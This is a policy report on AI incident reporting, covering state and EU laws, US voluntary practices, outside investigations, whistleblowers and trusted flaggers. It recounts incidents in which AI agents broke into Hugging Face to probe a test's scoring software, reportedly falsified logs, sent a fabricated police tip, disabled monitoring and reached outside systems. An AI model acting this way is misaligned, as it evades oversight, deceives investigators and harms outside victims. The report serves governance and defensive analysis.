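There is no sign that California has amended the law. On 4 September the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to negotiate a safety pact that third parties would verify, but said it should not replace government action. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has said Newsom should have accepted his broader original bill.

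California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then turned to older laws. On 16 November he sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and for public nuisance, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta also said OpenAI had failed to provide detailed information about dozens of other incidents.

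From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review does not cover "critical safety incident", the definition that caused the problem in July. New York has more flexibility. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that its financial services department, which houses DIGIT, has broad power to write regulations. The department could clarify what counts as deception, though it probably could not remove the injury requirements that the legislature wrote into the Act.

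### From event to detection, and from detection to notice

The table's deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident or comes to believe one has occurred, so they don't limit how long the company may take to notice one.

On 18 July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not detect this for 72 days, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga. That puts detection at around 28 September. Even if the tip had met a legal definition of a reportable incident, a 72-hour deadline starting at detection would have allowed Anthropic to wait until about 1 October, 75 days after the event.

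The delay in Australia is harder to interpret. OpenAI told the Australian authorities about a breach of the Medicare portal, the website for the country's public health insurance, 84 days after it happened. Those 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to find the breach and the time it then took to report it. If OpenAI found the breach after 82 days and reported it two days later, its monitoring failed, but it would have met a 72-hour rule that started on detection. If it found the breach after two days, its monitoring worked, but its managers or lawyers held up the warning for 82 days, which would have broken the rule.

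TechRadar also lists US State Department visa forms among the outside systems that agents reached. It gives no dates for that case, so the delay could have come before or after the company first had evidence of what the agent did. Officials investigating such cases need at least three dates from the company: when the agent acted, when someone at the company first had evidence of it, and when the company told the affected organisation.

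The Hugging Face case moved much faster. OpenAI identified its agents' likely role seven days after the attack ended and disclosed it a day later. By then the victim had already detected and announced the intrusion. By contrast, an agent that fills in a government form may leave nothing that looks like an attack.

Evidence can also be lost when an incident is detected late. Companies typically keep security logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. After 84 days, an Australian investigator relying on such logs would have had six days left to save the earliest records. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, longer than many companies keep their logs.

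To shorten the first period, the Code has providers watch news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents. Its drafters observed that the relevant information is often scattered and may be overwritten before a provider knows that something serious has happened. The monitoring that OpenAI proposed for California would address the same problem. A shorter reporting deadline wouldn't help with this, and could discourage a company from looking for incidents if finding one meant an immediate deadline.

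All the reports in the table go to public authorities. If a developer's agent attacks an organisation, none of the listed duties requires the developer to tell the victim, although data breach laws may require this if the agent exposed personal information. An authority could pass on a warning, but a victim that needs to cancel stolen passwords would benefit from hearing from the developer immediately.

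### Narrow or broad duties?

Narrow reporting duties keep officials from receiving too many trivial reports. AI agents fail often, and many of their odd actions are software bugs. Suppose five developers each reported 200 minor breaches of an agent's instructions a month, and an official spent four hours on each. The reports would take 4,000 hours a month, or about 25 full-time jobs, and an important one could go unread for weeks. Developers would also need lawyers and engineers to decide, often within three days, which events they had to report.

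The incidents known so far suggest that a moderately broader duty would be manageable. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. In about half of them, the action reached an outside party. A duty to report only those cases would have produced around 15 reports over that period. He estimates the total number of incidents at over 80. If each took an official 40 hours, 80 reports would take 3,200 hours, or about two people's work for a year. His company has an interest in drawing attention to these incidents, and a legal duty would probably uncover more of them, but the numbers are still far lower than in the example.

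Developers can face extra work when they have to report the same event to several governments. After the traffic crash, the software company and Heron's developer would have to make at least five reports between them. To reduce this duplication, the three states allow their authorities to accept an equivalent federal standard in place of their own reporting rules, though developers would still have to send New York copies of the federal reports. No general federal reporting duty exists yet, so this arrangement saves little work.

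Reports can also expose secrets. If OpenAI had reported the flaw in its package server before the server's maker could fix it, a leak of the report would have shown attackers how to exploit it. The three states exempt critical incident reports from their public records laws, and California must weigh trade secrets and security before it passes a report to other officials. These protections reduce the danger, but an agency that holds details of several laboratories' weaknesses becomes a more attractive target.

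The purpose of the state laws is one argument for broader reporting duties. California's legislature wrote that timely reports should help the government respond when advanced abilities emerge that may threaten the public. If reports are mostly required only after injuries or enormous losses, officials will often learn of an ability after it has caused its worst harm. The agents' escape in July injured nobody but revealed a great deal about what they could do.

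Voluntary disclosure filled the gap in that case, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent indefinitely. A company is much freer to stay silent when the victim has noticed nothing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* also lets members of the public report incidents confidentially, but this helps only those who know that an AI agent was involved. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

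A narrow definition also affects what legislators learn. Cal OES must send them its first yearly summary of reviewed critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the office keeps its view of the threshold, that summary could leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

A clearer trigger would be an agent gaining access to another organisation's systems without permission. Developers could apply it without estimating catastrophic risk or deciding whether the agent had been deceptive, and it would cover the Hugging Face incident even though nobody was hurt. California could require urgent reports only for such cases and let large developers include lesser failures in the summaries of risk from internal use that they already send to Cal OES, usually every three months. But Cal OES might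 then wait up to three months to hear about an agent that had disabled its own monitoring but had not yet left the developer's network.

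## What happens after an incident report, and how is candid reporting encouraged?

When an incident report reaches Cal OES or the AI Office, nobody has necessarily fixed anything yet. Suppose the report concerns the second logistics firm from the earlier example, where the hypothetical model Heron copied customer files to an outside server. Handling it properly takes six steps:

1. Triage: an official decides how urgent the report is. If the same version of Heron is running at other firms, they may need a warning that day.
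2. Preservation: the developer and the firm save the model version, its instructions and the logs before anything overwrites them.
3. Investigation: someone works out what Heron did, why it did it and why no safeguard stopped it.
4. Correction: the developer changes the model or its safeguards, and the firm cancels any passwords that Heron used.
5. Follow-up: an official later checks that the changes work.
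6. Sharing: other developers and their customers learn what failed, without the details that would help an attacker.

The third step is harder for AI systems than for ordinary software because an AI system may behave differently when investigators repeat the same conditions. Participants discussed this problem at a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If Heron copies the files in one run out of 200, investigators need about 600 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen again. Good records of the original run can save much of this work.

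Stopping an agent can also be difficult, because it may have access to several services, and disconnecting one computer doesn't cut off the rest of its access. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, assumes that incidents are inevitable, so its response framework assesses whether an organisation can monitor and contain its AI system. An organisation that can do neither may have to shut down far more than the part that failed.

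### The American guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. The agencies use "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's official term for AI. They define an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit a task or keep it under human oversight. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

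The lawyer Frances Green explains in the National Law Review that a computer system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The definitions would probably apply to Heron as follows.

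| Event | Classification |
|---|---|
| Heron copies customer files to an outside server on its own initiative | Control incident |
| Heron tries to copy the files, but a firewall stops it | Near miss |
| Heron disables its own monitoring but never leaves the developer's network | Control incident |
| Heron copies the files because a criminal hid an instruction in a web page | Not a control incident, because an adversary gave the instruction |
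| A thief steals Heron's weights | Cybersecurity incident only |

The hidden instruction in the table is a prompt injection. Someone studying why agents exceed their instructions can reasonably exclude it, because an outside attack needs a different remedy. But the firm may not know at first whether anyone tampered with Heron's instructions, so it would do better to report the event immediately and classify it later.

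The agencies ask companies to keep as evidence the model's weights, intermediate versions from training, the test environment, network logs, and records of actions that the agent attempted but the system rejected. Logs should carry timestamps and resist tampering. Human investigators should verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps them should come from a different family than the one under investigation.

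A company that can afford to train a trillion-parameter model should have little trouble storing copies of it. At 1,000 GB each, 50 copies would take 50,000 GB. Protecting privacy is harder, because prompts and records of an agent's actions may contain customers' secrets. MeriTalk reports that participants in the NIST workshop raised this conflict between logging and privacy. NIST plans further work on logging but has not set a deadline.

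Before restarting an agent, the company should check that its monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, perhaps by replaying the incident to see whether the new controls catch it. If the incident happened during training, penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it may teach the model to avoid the monitor instead of the forbidden action. The agencies therefore ask for recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

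The company should then notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including organisations it only passed through on the way to its target. After meeting its legal duties, it can voluntarily report incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says companies should also tell the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible".

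The practices help the organisations that agents break into much less. The Mitiga executive who wrote in TechRadar points out that none of the outside victims was training or evaluating an agent, so none belongs to the document's main audience. Victims have to find and cancel their own credentials, because a developer can revoke only those it controls. He also notes that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its software, the host computer and the network, but not the identity systems that record which account did what. Those records are useful because the agent does not write them.

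The agencies also do not address legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. Green advises companies to put investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve any available protection. This is sensible for a company expecting a lawsuit, but it could leave the most useful account of an incident in a lawyer's files.

### How outsiders investigated the Hugging Face breach

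METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face breach, and their findings came out on 26 August 2026 alongside OpenAI's technical report. METR, which described its investigation as brief, looked at how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board.

METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scoring software worked, and less at stealing the answers. If so, a developer that only hid its answers better might see the same thing happen again. But this conclusion is an inference, because an agent's written reasoning may be incomplete.

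VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If those logs were part of OpenAI's monitoring, the case for calling the break-in deceptive under California's law is stronger than the state's public position suggests.

The two organisations had no legal right to investigate, so they had only the access OpenAI agreed to provide. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the outside investigations of recent incidents as limited and voluntary. It says they produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was narrow. For example, a study of the agents' conduct cannot by itself establish whether managers ignored a warning about the test environment.

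In American aviation, a public body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. It can demand evidence but cannot fine anyone, and federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. The agency would need people who understand frontier models, but most of them work for the companies it would investigate or for the few evaluators those companies already use.

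### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI wants lawmakers to change the American state laws and the EU's rules in seven ways:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
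5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report from specified penalties.
7. Make developers plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The second proposal has the clearest support from events, because the Hugging Face agents were part of an internal test. Whether the first is practical depends on how broadly lawmakers define a near miss. Mitiga's estimate of 80 incidents in four months equals 240 a year. If near misses were 20 times as common, officials would receive 4,800 reports a year, and a team of 12 could read them at four hours each. But if developers ran a million agent tasks a day and safeguards blocked something in 1 per cent of them, reporting every blocked action would produce 10,000 reports a day, almost all of them trivial.

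A workable rule might cover only cases in which an incident would have happened but for one safeguard or luck. The logistics firm whose firewall stopped Heron would have to report under that rule, but a firm would not have to report that the first of five controls refused its agent's request for a forbidden file.

A way to trace agents would have helped Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it. A label that agents show to each website would help trace careless agents, but not an agent that removes its label. Developers could also record every outside address their agents contact and compare those records with a victim's logs. This works better when the agents cannot access the records, which is another reason for tamper-resistant logging.

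Developers that choose their own investigators may get lenient reports, as factories in Gujarat did when they chose their own auditors. A developer should pay for an investigation if it can, but a public body should choose the investigator. The law would also have to define "sufficiently serious". If it copied California's injury thresholds, the best-known incident of 2026 would not qualify.

The seventh proposal would fill a gap in the EU's rules. OpenAI notified the EU about the breach, but GovAI notes that the rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute found that details of how they use the agreement are unclear. Even if the agreement works well,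 a company outside the group, or a hospital using its members' products, may not receive any of this information.

### What aviation did about near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early after a misunderstanding and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar one. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

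The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics have since sent it more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year.

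Analysts at NASA read the reports, contact the reporter if they need to know more, and send alerts about urgent hazards. They remove the reporter's identity before adding a report to the public database. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

The system also protects people whose mistakes the FAA discovers in some other way. A pilot who filed a report within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. The FAA may still record the violation. The pilot therefore has a strong reason to report quickly, before knowing whether anyone else noticed.

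*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and treats near misses as incidents, alongside events that caused harm. The anonymity that NASA can give pilots in the aviation system would be hard to reproduce in AI, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that train frontier models. For example, a report about nearly 700 agents attacking a model-sharing platform would identify OpenAI even with every name removed.

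A neutral body could still take confidential reports from individual engineers, contractors and the firms that use AI agents. Once it had enough cases to hide the source of each, it could publish general findings, such as that agents often escape through servers that supply software packages. When developers report, limits on how officials may use the information would probably protect them better than anonymity would.

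### Cruise and the cost of leaving something out

The United States took a firmer approach to automated vehicles. In June 2021 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. At first they had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update.

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's report to NHTSA the next day described the collision but left out the dragging.

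California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

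The fines were tiny compared with the billions of dollars Cruise had cost General Motors. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, and it might have kept more of the regulators' trust if it had described the whole crash on the first day. The case also depended on evidence that Cruise did not fully control, including what regulators had learned from the video. An AI developer may hold every log of an internal incident, so an omission from its report would be much harder to notice.

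### Candour and liability

A good incident report explains what failed, when engineers knew about it and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer observes that plaintiffs and prosecutors would want the same information. Business professor Timothy Laseter worries that companies will hide weaknesses if they think a report automatically brings punishment or a shutdown (quoted in Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*).

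Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million in lawsuits and lost sales, while hiding it would cost $100 million if the truth came out. A company that cared only about money would report if it thought the chance of discovery was above 20 per cent. Lawmakers could lower that figure to 10 per cent by halving the cost of reporting or doubling the cost of being caught hiding an incident. They can also make discovery more likely through audits, tracing and whistleblowers.

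Three kinds of protection reduce the cost of reporting in different ways:

- Confidentiality keeps a report from the public and from rivals, though the authority that receives it may still act on it.
- A limit on use stops officials or plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence. They can still bring a case if they find the facts elsewhere.
- A safe harbour waives specified penalties for a company that reports on time and cooperates.

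A broad safe harbour could also encourage carelessness. If a developer could connect a hacking test to the internet, let its agents attack a hospital and avoid every penalty by filing a form, it would have less reason to build a secure test environment. The aviation rules address this by excluding accidents and deliberate violations from protection. An AI scheme could waive regulatory fines for prompt reports of unintentional incidents, while leaving victims free to claim compensation and withdrawing protection from companies that leave important information out of their reports.

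GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible because nobody has good evidence on how AI companies would respond to the protection. A pilot would need a way to tell whether extra reports came from the protection or from an increase in incidents.

### The White House channel

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website. The Force declared that reporting such incidents was a national security duty and not optional. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the news report of this statement mentioned no penalties or way of monitoring compliance. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work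 with a 120-day clock*, quotes a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked its vice chair, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Two days later, Clayton said mandatory reporting was under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The Force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, which makes them due on 1 February 2027 if counted from its creation on 4 October.

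The message had softened by November. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on November 12 Michael described progress on national reporting standards, and the task force discussed how critical infrastructure companies could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk relays a Bloomberg report that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones.

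The two accounts describe protections for different parties. A power company that reports an attack is usually the victim, so protecting it is fairly easy to justify. The developer whose agent carried out the attack has a weaker claim to protection. The administration has not published terms showing whether it intends to treat them alike.

Federal leniency would also have limits. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November to organise criminal and civil enforcement, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. If a federal agency waived a penalty, California's attorney general could normally still sue under state law, as he has sued OpenAI. A company's lawyers might therefore still advise it to say as little as possible. Congress could offer firmer protection, but the 2015 law that shields companies when they share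 information about cyber threats was due to expire in December 2026.

### Warnings between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to establish a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that they have published matching commitments in slightly different language, with the White House referring to "SI incidents" and the Chinese government to "AI incidents". Neither text defines the term it uses.

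Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach would come close to meeting Triolo's test but not Chan's.

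Triolo also thinks both governments first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise, a government could have a direct line to the other but not know about an incident it should report. Warnings can also contain sensitive information. If an American agent were spreading through Chinese hospitals, a useful alert would describe the flaws it exploited, and American hospitals might have the same flaws.

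US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed the plan for a direct channel in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen that week, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported on 19 November that the details were not yet settled.

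### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell an authority about an incident that their company has decided not to report. California's SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager if they reasonably believe the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

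These rules leave out many people who might notice a problem. An engineer who maintains the network may see strange traffic from an agent but have no formal responsibility for safety. If the agent only entered another company's system and read some files, the engineer may also struggle to show a catastrophic risk, although other whistleblower laws could apply.

In Europe, the AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, and EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Anonymity offers less protection when few people knew about the incident. If only four people knew that a monitor had been off for a week, a report about it would make all four suspects. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October is unlikely to encourage others to report, whatever the reason for it. A whistleblower's report can also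 be wrong or incomplete, so the authority needs the power to request logs from the company without revealing what prompted the request.

### Why more reports can mean fewer incidents

If a reporting scheme works, the number of reports may rise while safety improves. Suppose companies report 10 of the 100 incidents that occur in the first year. The next year only 60 incidents occur, but a new safe harbour raises the reporting rate from 10 to 30 per cent, so companies report 18. Reported incidents have risen by 80 per cent, although actual incidents have fallen by 40 per cent.

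NHTSA's crash figures had the same problem. In the first data NHTSA released, covering about ten months, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving driver assistance, or 70 per cent. Tesla had many cars with driver assistance on the road, and it learned through their data connections about crashes that other manufacturers might never hear of. NHTSA warned that it had not adjusted the figures for the number of vehicles or the distance they had travelled, so they could not show whose system was safest.

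Comparing official reports with a second, independent list of incidents gives an estimate of how many went unreported. Suppose outside researchers find 20 incidents in the second year, and six of them are also among the 18 official reports. That suggests a reporting rate of 30 per cent, which would put the total at about 60 incidents (18 ÷ 0.3). The method assumes that incidents on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the other. In practice, both lists will tend to include conspicuous incidents and miss less visible ones, so the estimate will usually be too low.

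Two public databases could supply such a list. People submit cases to the non-profit AI Incident Database, whose editors group press reports about the same event under one incident. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and classify news stories, and it includes "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm. Software can cover far more news than editors can and apply the same method every day, but editors can correct a misleading story or merge duplicates more carefully.

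Both projects help readers find examples and see which kinds of harm reach the press. They cannot be used to calculate an incident rate, because nobody knows how many AI systems were in use or how many incidents journalists missed. A burst of media interest can also raise the count by itself. Some incidents are hard for journalists to identify. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic did not detect it for 72 days. During that time, journalists could not have reported the tip as an AI incident unless someone else had worked out where it came from.

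### Incidents beyond the frontier developers

Most of these proposals concern a few very large companies. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this focus is too narrow. Their memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, responds to New York's RAISE Act and its computing threshold. An agent's danger also depends on how independently it acts, where people use it and which tools it has. A small model with access to a hospital's prescription system may deserve more attention than a much larger one that only answers questions.

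Open-weight models are the hardest case because people can download them and run them where the developer can't monitor their use. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can search its logs for misconduct. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to another, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. If such a worm escaped, the first useful report would probably come from a victim or a cloud provider.

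Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. They also call for standards for reports and the analysis that follows, cheaper ways to report, and rules on conflicts of interest. Investigators also need help because training can reward models for misleading testers, and scientists have no reliable way to prevent this.

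Requiring reports from every business that uses an agent would be excessive, because officials would have to read a great many reports of ordinary software faults. CSET's proposal combines mandatory reports from specified companies for defined incidents, a voluntary route for other cases, and an accessible form for the public. Reports could be mandatory for agents with broad powers in hospitals, banks or power networks, whatever the size of the model behind them. A small shop whose agent mistakenly ordered 400 umbrellas could use the voluntary route, and a few hundred similar reports might reveal a fault that no single shop would think worth investigating.

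## How can outside researchers and trusted flaggers report flaws and be heard?

Incident reports and whistleblowers' disclosures come mostly from people inside a company. Outsiders find problems too, often before anyone has suffered harm. A flaw is a weakness that could lead to harm, whereas an incident is something that has happened. The phrase university researchers found that switches off Heron's refusals is a flaw even if nobody misuses it. If a criminal uses it to plan a break-in and carries out the plan, the break-in is an incident.

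Someone who finds a flaw usually has no duty to report it, and may have broken the developer's terms of service to find it. A reporting channel therefore has to be safe and worth the trouble to use. It also needs a way to pick out the few good reports, which may arrive among thousands of mistaken ones. The European Union has a legal answer to this second problem, but it wrote the rules for content on online platforms, not for AI models.

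### Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act

Article 22 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, lets national regulators give expert organisations the status of trusted flagger. An organisation applies to the Digital Services Coordinator, the DSA regulator, in the EU country where it is based. According to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, it must show expertise in detecting illegal content, independence from online platforms, and diligent, accurate and objective work. The status applies throughout the EU, but only for the flagger's approved subjects, such as scams or child protection.

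A platform must handle trusted flaggers' notices before those of ordinary users and decide on them "without undue delay", though Article 22 does not specify a number of hours. The platform still judges whether the content is illegal and whether to remove it. Each trusted flagger must publish a yearly report on the notices it sent and what the platforms did about them.

A flagger can lose its status for sloppy work. Under the legal text, copied in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a platform must inform the coordinator if a flagger sends a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices. If the coordinator sees good reason to investigate, it suspends the flagger's status while it does so. Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer organisation, notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines the flagger must be able to respond before the coordinator revokes its status.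 The chance to respond matters because a platform may be tempted to complain about a flagger that costs it money.

Independence is harder to judge than accuracy. One flagger had to show that it took little or no money from platforms, but the Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, say platform funding is "not, in itself, incompatible" with independence. The Commission had not adopted a final version by mid-November.

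On 6 November 2026 there were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*), up from 46 about a year earlier. They include child protection hotlines, fact-checkers, consumer groups, anti-piracy firms and a few financial regulators. According to the draft guidelines, they submit only about 0.1 per cent of the notices that very large platforms receive.

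### What priority can achieve

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 notices, of which 200 are valid, and has time to check 1,000. If it picks them at random, it will find about 20 valid ones.

Suppose 300 of the notices come from trusted flaggers and half of those are valid. The platform checks them first and finds 150. The other 9,700 notices include only 50 valid ones, so checking 700 of the 9,700 will find about 3.6 more (700 × 50 ÷ 9,700). The total is about 154, nearly eight times as many for the same number of checks.

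This lowers the chance that the platform checks any one ordinary user's notice from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. The gain depends entirely on the flaggers' accuracy. If only 2 per cent of their notices were valid, the same as the average, the platform would again find only about 20 valid notices.

In this example, trusted flaggers send 3 per cent of the notices, 30 times their actual share on very large platforms. If they sent their actual share, ten of the 10,000 notices, and half were valid, the platform would find about 24 valid notices, four more than if it chose notices at random. At that scale, priority mostly helps the people whose cases a flagger takes up. That can still be worthwhile, since one notice about a child abuse image matters more than a hundred about fake handbags.

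### What flaggers have experienced

No one has yet shown how much the trusted flagger system reduces harm. *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) is the best account of how it works in practice. It is based on interviews with eight people from seven trusted flaggers, but none with platforms or regulators, so it reflects only the flaggers' view.

Becoming a flagger took one organisation six or seven months and more than 200 hours of work, and the status brought no funding. The reporting tools added to the workload. One flagger could submit at most ten web addresses at a time, through a link that expired after an hour. Another, which had previously reported by email, could submit 20 at a time to Meta. A flagger that dealt with intellectual property reported a very high success rate, but noted that such cases are more clear-cut than those involving political content.

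The public data are too poor to show whether platforms prioritize these notices. One interviewee had sent dozens of reports but thought that fewer than ten appeared in the EU's database of moderation decisions. At a workshop that Sekwenz and colleagues held afterwards, flaggers could not agree on when to start counting a platform's response time. If a platform acknowledges a notice after six days and removes the content a day later, the response time is seven days counted from when the notice was sent, or one day counted from the acknowledgement.

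Germany's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv, has had mixed results as a trusted flagger. heise online's *Digital Services Act* describes a seller who posed as a failing animal sanctuary and charged €25 for "handmade" cow shoes that cost €3 on the shopping site Temu; Facebook took seven days to react. Amazon, eBay, Facebook and Instagram generally responded to the federation's notices, but AliExpress deleted none of the three products it reported in 2025, including a toy that is illegal to sell in the EU. Three notices are too few to judge AliExpress by, but they show that priority does not guarantee removal. The federation has also complained to the German regulator about Google.

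### Does the system cover chatbots and image generators?

Article 22 of the DSA covers AI systems only indirectly. It applies to online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store information and spread it to the public at their users' request. A social network fits that definition, but a chatbot that answers one person in private generally does not. Some chatbots also search the web, but Article 22 is not among the DSA's rules for search engines.

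If someone generates an illegal image and posts it on a social network, a trusted flagger can report the post just as it could report a photograph, whether or not the network runs the image generator. The flagger can get the image removed, but Article 22 gives it no right to have the company fix the generator.

Trusted flaggers' notices are unsuited to reporting flaws in AI models. A notice identifies specific items that the flagger considers illegal (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). The phrase that switches off Heron's refusals is not illegal content, and deleting one of Heron's answers would not stop the next user from getting the same one. Neither the DSA nor the AI Act creates a trusted-flagger status for AI models as such, and nor do the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers.

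### Alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Act's nearest equivalent is the "qualified alert" in Article 90. The AI Office's scientific panel can send one if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must include the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and contact details for the model's provider.

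A trusted flagger sends its notice to a company, which must give it priority, while the panel sends its alert to a regulator, which can choose to demand documents or evaluate the model. The alert could therefore have more serious consequences for a developer, but it would probably be a slow way to get a single jailbreak fixed.

The university team that found Heron's phrase could not send a qualified alert itself and would have to persuade the panel that the problem was serious enough for one. A phrase that made Heron tell offensive jokes would hardly qualify, but one that reliably got it to help with attacks on power networks might.

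### Authorised testers in Britain

Some flaws are illegal to test for. A researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce child abuse imagery may commit a crime if it does. The developer's own staff face the same problem. A company's promise not to sue doesn't solve it, because a company cannot waive the criminal law.

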